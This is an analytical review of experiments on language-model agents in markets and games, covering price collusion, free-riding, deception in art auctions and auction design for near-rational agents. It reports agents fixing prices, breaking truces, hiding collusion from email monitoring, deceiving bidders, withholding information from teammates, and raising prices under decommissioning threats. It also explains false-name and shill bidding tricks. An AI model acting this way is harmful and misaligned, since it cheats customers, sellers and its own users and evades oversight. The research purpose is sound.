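| o4-mini | Yes | 62% |
| Qwen3 235B | Optional, setting not stated | 57% |
| o3 | Yes | 51% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | No | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Off | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 32% |
| Grok 3 Mini | Yes | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | No | 26% |
| GPT-4o | No | 23% |
| Grok 3 | No | 19% |

Excluding Qwen, the six models that reasoned average 55% and the other six average 31%. The pattern also holds within companies. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored high in 71% of games and its other model in 26%, although both were built from the same base model. OpenAI's two reasoning models, at 62% and 51%, were well above GPT-4o, and both of xAI's reasoning models were above Grok 3. The maker alone can't explain the order, since xAI has both the highest and the lowest figure.

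Reasoning doesn't explain the whole ranking either. Grok 3 Mini ran at high reasoning effort but ranked below Mistral Medium 3 and both Claude models, which all ran without reasoning. Size doesn't seem to matter much. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high more often than o3, although it is sold as the smaller model, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were only four percentage points apart. Reasoning training probably increases attempts to collude, but other parts of a company's training probably affect them about as much.

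The scores are a rough measure because they come from a single judge that was also one of the contestants. They reflect conduct rather than how far prices rose, so a model that writes more explicit plans may score higher without doing more harm. Different models played in the same games, so a model's score could also depend on which other models were there to propose or accept a deal.

The judge also counted deals between buyers and sellers. In one game, Claude Opus 4 agreed to ask $40 while a buyer bid $64, so they would trade at $52, and scored 9. Such a deal can shut out other traders, but it is closer to ordinary bargaining than to a cartel. The prompt may also have raised every model's score, because it described the model as solely an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system.

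### When collusion costs sellers money

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, measured profits as well as conduct. Five sellers had costs of $80 per unit and five buyers valued each unit at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Each trader could trade one unit per round for 30 rounds, so at most 150 trades were possible. The last column is a rough estimate of the number of sales, calculated by dividing total profit by the average profit per sale.

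| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Implied trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no chat | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, chat | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1, chat and pressure for profit | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| GPT-4.1, chat and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| GPT-4.1, chat, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chat, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
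| Both models, chat, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |

When they could chat, GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and charged more, but they sold far less. The buyers were also language models and could refuse to trade. When the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that didn't keep profit margins healthy, prices rose to $96.26 and trades fell further. The sellers had learned to hold out for a high price, but not how high a price their customers would accept, which a good cartel also needs to know.

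Chance could explain the gap in profit, since the plausible range runs from $381 to $521 with chat and from $385 to $919 without. Coordination didn't always go with lower profits, as GPT-4.1 coordinated more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and earned more. Comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because they come from different makers and GPT-4.1 isn't a reasoning model.

The overseer was another model that read the sellers' messages, and sellers were told they could lose their licences. Once the overseer found strong evidence of collusion, the software limited messages to five characters, and some sellers then sent arrows to suggest price changes. Prices fell on average, but they returned to $96.16 when the chief executive's message was also present.

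### Collusion that outlasts its reward

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, October 2026) tests whether models stop colluding once collusion no longer benefits them. Its two agents check each other's programming work rather than trade in a market. A rule forbids them to accept work without reading a complete log, but the logs never fit into the short messages the agents can send, so obeying the rule means rejecting everything. The agents are rewarded for correct verdicts, which usually favours accepting. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive when both agents accept despite the rule.

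He saved 15 histories per model at the second such episode, then resumed each under different conditions. All three models ran at high reasoning effort.

| Share of later episodes that were collusive | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents learn that the reward has stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
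| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a reward, the agents gained nothing by accepting and still broke the rule, so the collusion that remained looks more like habit than strategy. The unexplained penalty was a weaker test because, if the work was good, the penalty apparently only cancelled the 10-point reward, which left accepting no worse than rejecting.

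Replacing one agent ended mutual acceptance only while the reward was off. With the reward on, collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model. Making it possible to send complete logs worked much better. When Cahyono then planted faulty work, the agents that had colluded accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

Cahyono also tried Fish and colleagues' pricing market and a double auction with GPT-6 Luna. Neither gave a usable test, because even agents with no shared history didn't price competitively, so it remains unclear whether price-fixing would persist in the same way there.

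### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

The company Andon Labs has tested newer models in Vending-Bench Arena, where each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the models can email one another under pseudonyms. In the test of Claude Mythos Preview, the prompt included a threat to shut down agents that earned too little, according to a reference page called *Andon Labs*.

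Newer models have not been steadily more or less collusive. Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel and recruited all three of its rivals, according to Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models and also did worse at the business. But in an Arena contest between Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the later Claude Fable 5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

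In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. If the two models were equally prone to collude, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. All these Claude models can reason, so the differences between them probably come more from how Anthropic trained each one than from whether it reasons.

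In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to sell drinks that all three bought at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026). If 90 customers all bought the cheapest bottle, three sellers charging $2.15 would each make a profit of $19.50, while a single seller charging $2.14 would make $57.60.

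TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. TechFeed gives final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi. Kimi broke the fewest truces and had the lowest balance, but purchasing and stocking also affect balances, so these results don't show that breaking truces increased profits.

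Fable 5 also found a way to collude that its emails would not reveal. In one case NeuronFeed describes, the model refused an invitation to fix prices but privately planned to match its competitors' prices.

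## Free-riding, deception and other gaps in the rules

Sellers who fix prices gain at their customers' expense. Participants can also gain at their own group's expense by free-riding, which means letting others pay for something the whole group shares. Other gaps in the rules let participants profit by misleading rivals or bidding under several names.

### Why contributing nothing is dominant

In a public-goods game, each player receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common fund. The organiser multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing. With *N* players, an endowment of *e* and a multiplier of *α*, a player who contributes *c* earns

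*e* − *c* + *α* × (total contributions) ÷ *N*

If seven players have 20 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, a token put in the fund returns only 1.6 ÷ 7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the player who contributed it.

| What the other six do | She contributes 20 | She contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32.0 | 47.4 |
| Three contribute 20 | 18.3 | 33.7 |
| None contributes | 4.6 | 20.0 |

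Contributing nothing earns her 15.4 tokens more in every row, so it is a dominant strategy. But if all seven players reason this way, each ends up with 20 tokens instead of 32. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), people usually start by contributing about half of their tokens, then slowly cut back, though not quite to zero.

### A choice between two groups

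In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had language models play a version of the public goods game with a way to enforce contributions. In each round, players first choose between two groups, each with its own fund. After contributing, every player has another 20 tokens. In one group, members can spend these to reward or punish each other. Each token spent gives the recipient one token as a reward or takes away three as a punishment. The other group has no sanctions, so its members keep the extra tokens.

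Sanctions can make free-riding unprofitable. If each of six contributors spends one token on punishing the seventh player, she loses 18 tokens, more than the 15.4 she gained by contributing nothing. But each of the six would rather leave the punishing to the other five, which is also free-riding.

Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds without being able to talk. They saw records of recent rounds with the players' identities hidden. The prompts included the rules and a request for the best strategy, but no stated goal for the players.

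| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Tokens earned per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
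| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 39.8 |

The first four models are conventional and contributed 15.4 tokens on average. The rest are reasoning models and contributed 9.5. The conventional models chose the group with sanctions 89% of the time, and the reasoning models 58%. People in the 2006 experiment this design is based on contributed 18.3 tokens on average, close to Llama's figure. They punished more often than they rewarded, whereas the models preferred rewards, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all.

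Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe four patterns over time. All four conventional models became or stayed cooperative. The contributions of o1-mini fell to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept contributing around 10 tokens whatever happened. Both o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort switched back and forth between contributing and free-riding, though each was run only once because of the cost.

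The paper's subtitle, which describes reasoning models as becoming free-riders, fits o1-mini much better than the others. o3-mini's average contributions rose with reasoning effort. At their level of contribution, the high-effort players would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round without punishment, but punishments must have reduced each player's earnings by more than 10 tokens. That left them with less than the 40 tokens they would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing and punished nobody.

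o1-mini still tended to free-ride when the game changed. When the multiplier rose to 2.5, contributors lost less on each token and the group gained more, yet o1-mini's average contribution fell to 1.4 tokens. A prompt that described the game as a community project cut its free-riding from 69% to 46%. Each variation had only one run.

### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

The models in that experiment differ in more than reasoning. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first made a cleaner comparison, varying only how much GPT-4o wrote before deciding. In their public-goods game, four players each have 100 points and either contribute all of them or keep them. The fund is doubled and split equally among the four, so a player who contributes 100 points gets 50 of them back. GPT-4o played a single round, 100 times per condition.

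GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly. With five or six written reasoning steps, the rate dropped by about 60%, and with 15 steps it was 33%. Asking GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again also cut contributions, by about 58%. A request to reconsider can imply that the first answer was wrong, which may explain some of the drop after reflection. It can't explain the drop with written reasoning steps, because there GPT-4o made only one decision.

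Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models in six games. In the dictator game, a model decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player can give 100 points to the other, who receives double. The third is the public-goods game. The table shows results without and with reasoning.

| Pair | Share given away (dictator) | Cooperated (prisoner's dilemma) | Contributed (public goods) |
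|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47% → 30% | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41% → 32% | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% |

Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every comparison, and two of the pairs go from almost always cooperating to rarely doing so. But the size of the drop varies widely by developer. DeepSeek-V3 seldom cooperated even without reasoning. The Claude pair is the only one that uses the same model with and without reasoning, and extended thinking lowered its cooperation by just 4 to 6 percentage points in the last two games. The differences within the other pairs may come more from training than from thinking time.

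The other three games tested whether models would give up points to enforce fair behaviour. In one, a model could give up 6 points to take 30 from a player who had harmed someone else. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models punished more with reasoning in this game, so reasoning affected enforcement less consistently than it affected giving.

### Mixing stronger and weaker models

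Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups for ten rounds. If two copies of GPT-4o each contribute their 100 points and two copies of o1 contribute nothing, the fund of 200 points doubles to 400 and each player receives 100. The GPT-4o players end the round with the 100 points they started with, while the o1 players have 200.

In the mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o responded by contributing less over time. In groups with two of each model, the contribution rate started at about 58% and ended below 50%, although o1 had begun to contribute more.

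All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. These figures appear to count only what a group gained beyond its starting points, since four players who always contribute would gain exactly 4,000 over ten rounds. Adding the 4,000 points each group could have kept brings the totals to about 7,930 and 4,740. The gap is still large, but the ratio falls from about 5.3 to 1.7.

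Someone choosing a model to play for them in a group whose other members already contribute would therefore do better with o1, at least at first. But if everyone in the group chose o1, they would all end up worse off.

### Free-riding as correct play

In a single round, a player ends up with the most points by keeping their own rather than contributing. This breaks no rule and misleads nobody, but it becomes exploitation when the designer was relying on contributions, as with a fund meant to pay for neighbourhood repairs.

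The prompts in both experiments didn't tell the players what goal to pursue, so a model that contributed was not making a mistake either. When o1-mini wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff", it had chosen that goal itself. A model acting for a user might do the same if the user didn't say how much they cared about the group.

Reasoning made the models' choices more self-interested, but they did not always maximise their own payoffs. In the dictator game, o1 gave away 42% of its points and DeepSeek-R1 28%, although giving earned them nothing.

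In repeated play, contributing nothing is an equilibrium but not the only one. Li and Shirado didn't tell the models how many rounds there would be, so grim trigger, the strategy that can keep sellers' prices high, can also sustain contributions. A player who keeps contributing earns 200 points a round, while one who stops earns 250 once and 100 in each later round. Stopping therefore brings no gain if a point in the next round is worth at least a third of a point now. However, the o1 groups stayed near 20% throughout. Each player may have been responding sensibly to the others, but the groups missed an equilibrium in which every player would have earned more.

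Self-interest also can't explain every refusal to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested groups of ten copies of the same model. Each copy had two tasks that required information held by the others. The copies could request and send information for free, and were told to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asks and always helps. Groups of o3-mini reached 50%, and groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79%. Across eight models, general capability didn't predict how many tasks a group completed.

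Yadav and colleagues then had the software make all the necessary requests, so that the models mainly had to answer them. Groups of o3 reached 15% of the program's output and o3-mini 17%, compared with 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the software answered requests instead, both OpenAI models exceeded 90%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models were withholding information. But o3-mini had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game, so it may have coped badly with so many automatic requests. Either way, neither model gained anything, so this was a failure to follow instructions rather than exploitation.

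### Models from 2026

Newer experiments don't reproduce the sharp divide between reasoning and conventional models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-goods game. In single rounds, all six consistently refused to cooperate, regardless of size or whether they reasoned. The researchers had told the models to pursue their own payoff, so refusing was the right choice in most of these games. When the goal is clear, recent models apparently don't need extended reasoning to work out that free-riding gives them a higher payoff.

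*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. The models played similarly in competitive games, including auctions, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Part of that range is due to differences in opponents, because a model that returns cooperation will cooperate more with a more cooperative partner. Opus and eight other leading models played only against fixed programs, while the other 16 also played each other.

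Some narrower comparisons avoid this problem. Cooperation fell from 50% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. The standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and the thinking version 26.5%, and the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 were within a percentage point of each other. The developer's training therefore seems to matter much more than whether the model reasons before acting.

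Overall cooperation rates also don't show how strategically a model cooperates. In many of Affonso's games, the players were told there would be ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and more than half the time up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when the opponent could no longer retaliate.

One of the programs, tit-for-tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns 3 points each, mutual refusal earns 1, and refusing while the other cooperates earns 5. The best reply to tit-for-tat is Gemini's pattern of cooperating nine times and then refusing, which earns 32 points. Cooperating throughout is nearly as good, at 30 points, but GPT-5 Nano's constant refusal would have earned only 14.

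Other recent reasoning models also adjust to their partners. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

### Deception in art auctions

Free-riders don't have to hide anything, but bidders may gain by misleading each other. If a painting can be resold, the others take one bidder's enthusiasm as a sign that it is worth more, so a bidder who pretends to be uninterested may face lower rival bids. In a second-price auction with private values, pretending shouldn't help, because the others' best bids don't depend on how much she values the item.

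*Do Language Models Deceive?*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, reports that several leading models used deception in 44% of competitive interactions in art auctions, although nobody had told them to. Their tactics included feigning disinterest and misdirecting other bidders, and their private reasoning differed from what they told those bidders.

The 44% is hard to interpret because the models classified their own tactics. A candid model might label as deceptive the same ordinary bargaining that another calls prudent. The figure also combines different models, so it doesn't show whether stronger ones deceived more. Nor does it show whether deception lowered the price.

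The models recognised masterpieces by sight but assigned them little value without documents about their origin. With documents, their valuations rose by orders of magnitude, so a dishonest seller could presumably deceive them with forged papers.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) compares reasoning and conventional models as competing bidders. The models usually deceived even when the prompt didn't mention deception. Permission to deceive raised the deception score of GPT-5's bids from 0.64 to 0.78, but its win rate stayed below 12%. Reasoning models invented more elaborate stories without winning more, and put more of their reasoning into the lies than into choosing when a lie would help. Strong conventional models won 80% of the time when the prompt didn't mention deception and 66% when it allowed it.

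A more objective test compares what a model announces with what it does. In *When Agents Lie*, three models wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90% of the broken announcements were already planned in private rather than decided on after the announcement. How often each model broke its announcements varied with the situation.

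The separate planning stage may encourage such behaviour. Shi, Zhang and colleagues left that stage out in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* and let GPT-5.4 agents talk freely while gathering resources. Agents with a shared goal deceived in 29% of messages, compared with 22% for competing agents. If deception were mainly a way to beat rivals, the competing agents should have deceived more. A high deception rate is therefore weak evidence of exploitation. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* offers a better measure by sorting broken promises by their effects on the agent's own payoff and on the group's. The art-auction results would be more informative if they included how much each deception earned.

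### One bidder with two names

Some rules are open to a participant who pretends to be several people. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction extends the second-price rule to several items. Bidders report what each combination is worth to them, and the auction chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each winner then pays the amount by which their presence reduces the value that the others receive:

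payment = (others' best total without the winner) − (others' total in the chosen allocation)

A bidder who uses only one name cannot gain by misreporting what the items are worth to them. Suppose the auction has two items. Ann wants only the pair, which is worth $100 to her. Ben values each item at $40. If both are honest, Ann wins the pair and pays $80, the value that Ben would otherwise have received. Ben could win by claiming that the pair is worth $101 to him, but he would pay $100 for items he values at $80.

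Now suppose Ben registers twice. One name bids only for A and the other only for B.

| Each name's bid | Each name pays | Ben's total payment | Ben's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | loses | $0 | $0 |
| $60 | $40 | $80 | $0 |
| $80 | $20 | $40 | $40 |
| $100 | $0 | $0 | $80 |

In the last row, the auction awards A and B to Ben's two names because their $100 bids total $200. The first name pays nothing because the other bidders' winning bids would total $100 with or without it. The same is true of the second name. Ben gets both items for free, although Ann valued them more, and the seller's revenue falls from $80 to zero.

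The trick amounts to a bidding ring with one member, so Ben needs no side payments and can't be betrayed. It does carry some risk, because a third bidder might offer $90 for A alone. Ben would then pay $90 for A under the first of his names and get B for nothing, losing $10 overall.

To find this strategy, a bidder has to notice that each false name's bid lowers the other's payment. A reasoning model could work this out from the stated rules, and software agents can often open accounts more easily than people can. To test this, researchers could let a model choose between one account and two, then vary the rivals' bids so that a second account sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. A model that understood the gap would use a second account only when it helped. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off would show whether reasoning helps it find the gap.

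### Sellers who bid in their own auctions

In shill bidding, a seller bids under another name to raise the price. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at $45 and $20, so an honest auction brings $20. A false bid of $40 raises the price to $40, but a false bid of $50 wins and leaves the seller with the item. The seller therefore needs a good estimate of the highest bidder's value.

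The second-price rule doesn't protect bidders from this. Bidding $45 is still a dominant strategy for the first bidder, because she can't change the false bid by bidding less. In a sealed first-price auction, a losing shill bid doesn't directly affect the price.

A more rational bidder can be easier to exploit with false bids. A seller who knew what the item was worth to the user could place a false bid just below the bid of an accurate model such as GPT-5-mini. The seller would have to leave a wider margin against a weaker model, or risk outbidding it and keeping the item.

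## Whether rules can be designed for near-rational agents

Designers have always had to treat auction theory's predictions with caution because people make mistakes. If software agents do most of the bidding, designers may be able to rely on those predictions more, and some researchers already do.

### The argument from 2015

The idea of designing rules for near-rational agents is older than large language models. In *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory, which they called *machina economicus*. They argued that if AI systems become rational, or close enough to rational that it is useful to think of them that way, economists' theories of good rules may suit them better than they suit people. The best rules for AI systems might also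 look quite different from those tailored to people.

In a 2015 interview with Harvard's engineering school, David Parkes gave the revelation principle as an example of what economics has to offer. It states that if a mechanism reaches some outcome in equilibrium, so can one that asks participants for their true preferences and does the strategic calculation for them. In a first-price auction with three bidders, for example, the platform could ask for each bidder's value and bid two thirds of it on their behalf. Reporting honestly is then a best reply to honest rivals, because two thirds was already the best bid, but participants have to be rational enough to see this.

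*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists' usual assumption of utility maximisation often fits language-model agents better than it fits humans, because developers explicitly train and deploy these agents to optimise objectives. This supports the view that an agent maximises something, but not that it maximises what its user wants. For example, the bargaining models that learned to close deals at poor prices were pursuing the objective they were trained on.

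Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google have since used the assumption to derive guarantees for markets where AI agents bid for the right to answer a user's prompt (*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, 2026). An agent's value is the reward it expects for its answer, minus the cost of producing it. Most recent designs for such markets use strategy-proof rules, but Trivedi and colleagues defend the first-price auction because the winner pays its own bid, so nobody has to trust the platform to report the second-highest bid honestly.

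The drawback is that agents of unequal strength shade by different amounts, so the wrong one may win. Even so, in any equilibrium the winner's value averages at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best available. The guarantee improves if at least two agents always value the prompt at some fraction *α* of the average best value. Competition between them secures that fraction, and equilibrium bidding secures at least 63% of the rest:

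guaranteed share = *α* + 0.63 × (1 − *α*)

If *α* is one half, the guarantee is 82%. It is weaker if strong competitors are usually but not always present. If two agents reach 90% of the average best value at least 90% of the time, the guarantee stays at about 63%. With four such agents it is 74%, and with sixteen it is 84%. In simulated auctions based on EmbedLLM, a dataset for assigning prompts to models, the losses were often much smaller than in these worst cases.

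All these figures assume that agents play an equilibrium and never bid above their value, but Claude 3.5 Haiku often bid above its value in second-price auctions. One of the paper's bounds holds even if agents are irrational, because the winner's value is always at least the lowest value among the bidders. If a platform admits only agents that value a prompt at between $90 and $100, the winner's value will be at least 90% of the highest value, even if the agents bid at random.

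### What "near-rational" has to cover

A designer who relies on near-rational agents is making three separate claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: the agent picks a nearly best action for the payoffs it is given | State the payoffs, calculate the best action and measure how much payoff the agent loses |
| Consistency: it does so however the rules are worded | Describe the same rules in many ways, and add rules that sound similar but work differently |
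| Faithfulness: the payoffs it pursues are those of the person it acts for | Let users say what they want in their own words, then ask whether they accept its choices once they understand the consequences |

Nearly all the auction experiments test accuracy. But accuracy doesn't guarantee consistency across wordings: Claude Sonnet 5 bid perfectly until the wording changed. A test of consistency should report the worst result across wordings, not the average, because a platform usually shows every bidder the same text, and that text may be the wording that produces bad bids.

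Faithfulness is the hardest to test, because an experiment that states the payoffs assumes it. Hoshino and colleagues describe consistency with a person's preferences as a prerequisite for delegating important decisions, but they gave their agents a finished ranking, and real users give vaguer instructions. Suppose an item is worth $20 to a user, and her agent concludes from their conversation that it is worth $30. In a second-price auction against two truthful rivals with values spread evenly from $0 to $49, the agent bids $30, which looks truthful to the auctioneer. The agent now also wins when the highest rival bid is between $20 and $30, and the losses from those wins exactly cancel the gains from the others, so the user's expected profit is zero.

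### Small gains from lying and small mistakes

Designers can also relax the requirement on the rule. A mechanism is approximately strategy-proof if no misreport gains more than a small amount *ε*:

*u*(truth, others' reports) ≥ *u*(any other report, others' reports) − *ε*

In a second-price auction where the winner also pays a fee of 1% of their own bid, honest bidding is not a dominant strategy, because a lower bid reduces the fee. But if nobody's value is above $49, no bidder can gain more than 49 cents by lying, so the auction is approximately strategy-proof with *ε* equal to $0.49.

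A small gain can still motivate a very large lie. If a perfectly rational bidder with a value of $49 knows that nobody else will bid, she would offer one cent to save almost the whole fee.

In an ordinary second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding her true value. A near-rational bidder departs from this only through mistakes that cost her little on average. Her bid can still be many dollars away from her value if rival bids rarely fall between the two.

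Both conditions are stated in terms of payoffs, so neither limits how far a report can be from the truth. But prices and allocations depend on the reports. Even if a designer knows that agents lose almost nothing from their errors, the designer still has to work out how those errors affect everyone else.

### The LLM-rationality model

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) tries to build agents' errors into the theory. In Guo's LLM-rationality model, an agent correctly evaluates every contingency up to a certain number of steps ahead. The probability that it fails to choose the best reply among the strategies it can assess at that depth is at most a fixed error rate.

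Guo measured this rate on 500 games from GTBench, a collection of strategy games for language models, by counting how often a model departed from optimal play in games that need at most two steps of lookahead. Guo then added a small term for prompts that reverse a model's preferences. The totals are 0.127 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.157 for GPT-4, 0.207 for Llama-3-70B and 0.220 for Mixtral-8x22B.

An error rate is a poor measure of near-rationality because it doesn't reflect how much each error costs. Suppose two agents each bid for a user with a value of $20 in the auction above, and both bid truthfully 84% of the time. An agent that bids 10% too low the rest of the time loses about 0.4% of its expected profit, while one that bids 50% too high loses 16%.

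Multiplying the error rate by the largest possible loss gives a valid upper limit on the average loss, but one too high to be useful. For GPT-4 the limit would be 0.157 × $49, or $7.69 per auction, nearly twice the $4.08 that a truthful bidder earns on average. The four models are also old, and Guo calls the measurements illustrative. GPT-6 Astra's nearly error-free card play suggests that the strongest models now make far fewer errors.

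Guo also argues that the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction fails when an agent's valuation depends on its prompt. The proof contains a sign error that reverses the payment rule described earlier. With one item and a best rival bid of $40, the winner would receive $40 instead of paying it, so bidders would exaggerate their valuations.

With the correct sign, a bidder's payoff is the total value of the allocation minus an amount she can't influence. The auction picks the allocation with the highest reported total value, so she does best by reporting her valuation truthfully, whatever valuation the prompt produces.

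The theorem still reflects a real problem. If an agent values an item at $45 under one prompt and $30 under another, the auction rewards it for honestly reporting whichever value the prompt produces, but can't reveal which one is its user's. This is a failure of faithfulness to the user, and a different auction format won't fix it.

Guo recommends obviously strategy-proof formats and offers a limit on how often a prompt will reverse an agent's choice:

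*T* × (*σ*/*δ*)²

*T* is the number of decision points, *σ* measures how far prompts shift the agent's valuations, and *δ* is the smallest margin by which the worst honest outcome beats the best dishonest one. With ten decision points and a ratio of 1/20, the limit is 2.5%. In an ascending-clock auction, a bidder who stays may get nothing and one who leaves gets nothing, so the margin is zero and the formula gives no limit. Yet the clock improved the weaker models' bids more than any other format did, partly because errors near a bidder's value barely reduce its payoff. A count of errors doesn't capture this.

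### What a wrong assumption costs

In the experiments' second-price auction, three bidders have values drawn uniformly from $0 to $49. If all three bid their true values, the price is the second-highest value, which averages $24.50. GPT-4o's bids averaged 88% of value. If all three bidders bid 88% of their values, the average price falls to $21.56, but the item still goes to the bidder who values it most.

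If only some bidders shade their bids, the bidder who values the item most can lose. For example, a bidder with a value of $33 who shades to $29.04 loses to a truthful bidder with a value of $30. The table uses the same assumptions.

| Bidders who offer 88% of value | Average price | Wrong winner | Value lost per auction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.50 | 0% | $0.00 |
| One | $23.42 | 7.5% | $0.16 |
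| Two | $22.42 | 8.0% | $0.18 |
| All three | $21.56 | 0% | $0.00 |

The wrong bidder wins fairly often in the mixed cases, but little value is lost because this only happens when the two highest values are close. The highest value averages $36.75, so even an 18-cent loss is less than half a percent of it. The loss is greater with a bigger error. If one bidder offers two thirds of her value, as Sonnet 5 did under the menu wording, the wrong bidder wins 19% of the time and the average loss is $1.06.

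When only one bidder shades her bid, the 16 cents is also what she loses by shading, about 4% of her expected profit. In the example, she misses the chance to pay $30 for an item worth $33 to her, and society loses the same $3 because the item goes to someone who values it at $30. The two losses are equal in any second-price auction with truthful rivals, so a bidder whose mistakes cost her little can't reduce efficiency much.

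The seller has no such protection. When all three bidders shade by 12%, the seller loses $2.94 per auction and the bidders gain that amount, so the bidders' users have no collective reason to complain.

The assumption matters even more when a seller chooses between formats. In theory, first-price and second-price auctions both raise $24.50 here, but GPT-4o bids too high in first-price auctions and too low in second-price ones. If three copies of GPT-4o always bid its average share of value, 82% in the first-price auction and 88% in the second-price auction, the first raises $30.14 and the second $21.56. A seller who trusted the theory would think the formats equivalent, although the first-price auction raises 40% more at the users' expense. With GPT-5-mini bidding, the theory would be almost exactly right.

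### Comparing the designer's options

Letting agents bargain without a mechanism is not a promising alternative. Hoshino and colleagues found that their five matching rules generally produced more stable and more efficient matchings than free negotiation did.

A strategy-proof rule is a good starting point because an agent doesn't have to forecast its rivals' bids, and the agent's errors do limited harm to efficiency. The first-price auction is easier to audit, as Trivedi and colleagues argue, but bidders do have to make that forecast. A platform could get some of both advantages by running a second-price auction and publishing verifiable records of the bids, so that bidders wouldn't have to trust it to report the price correctly.

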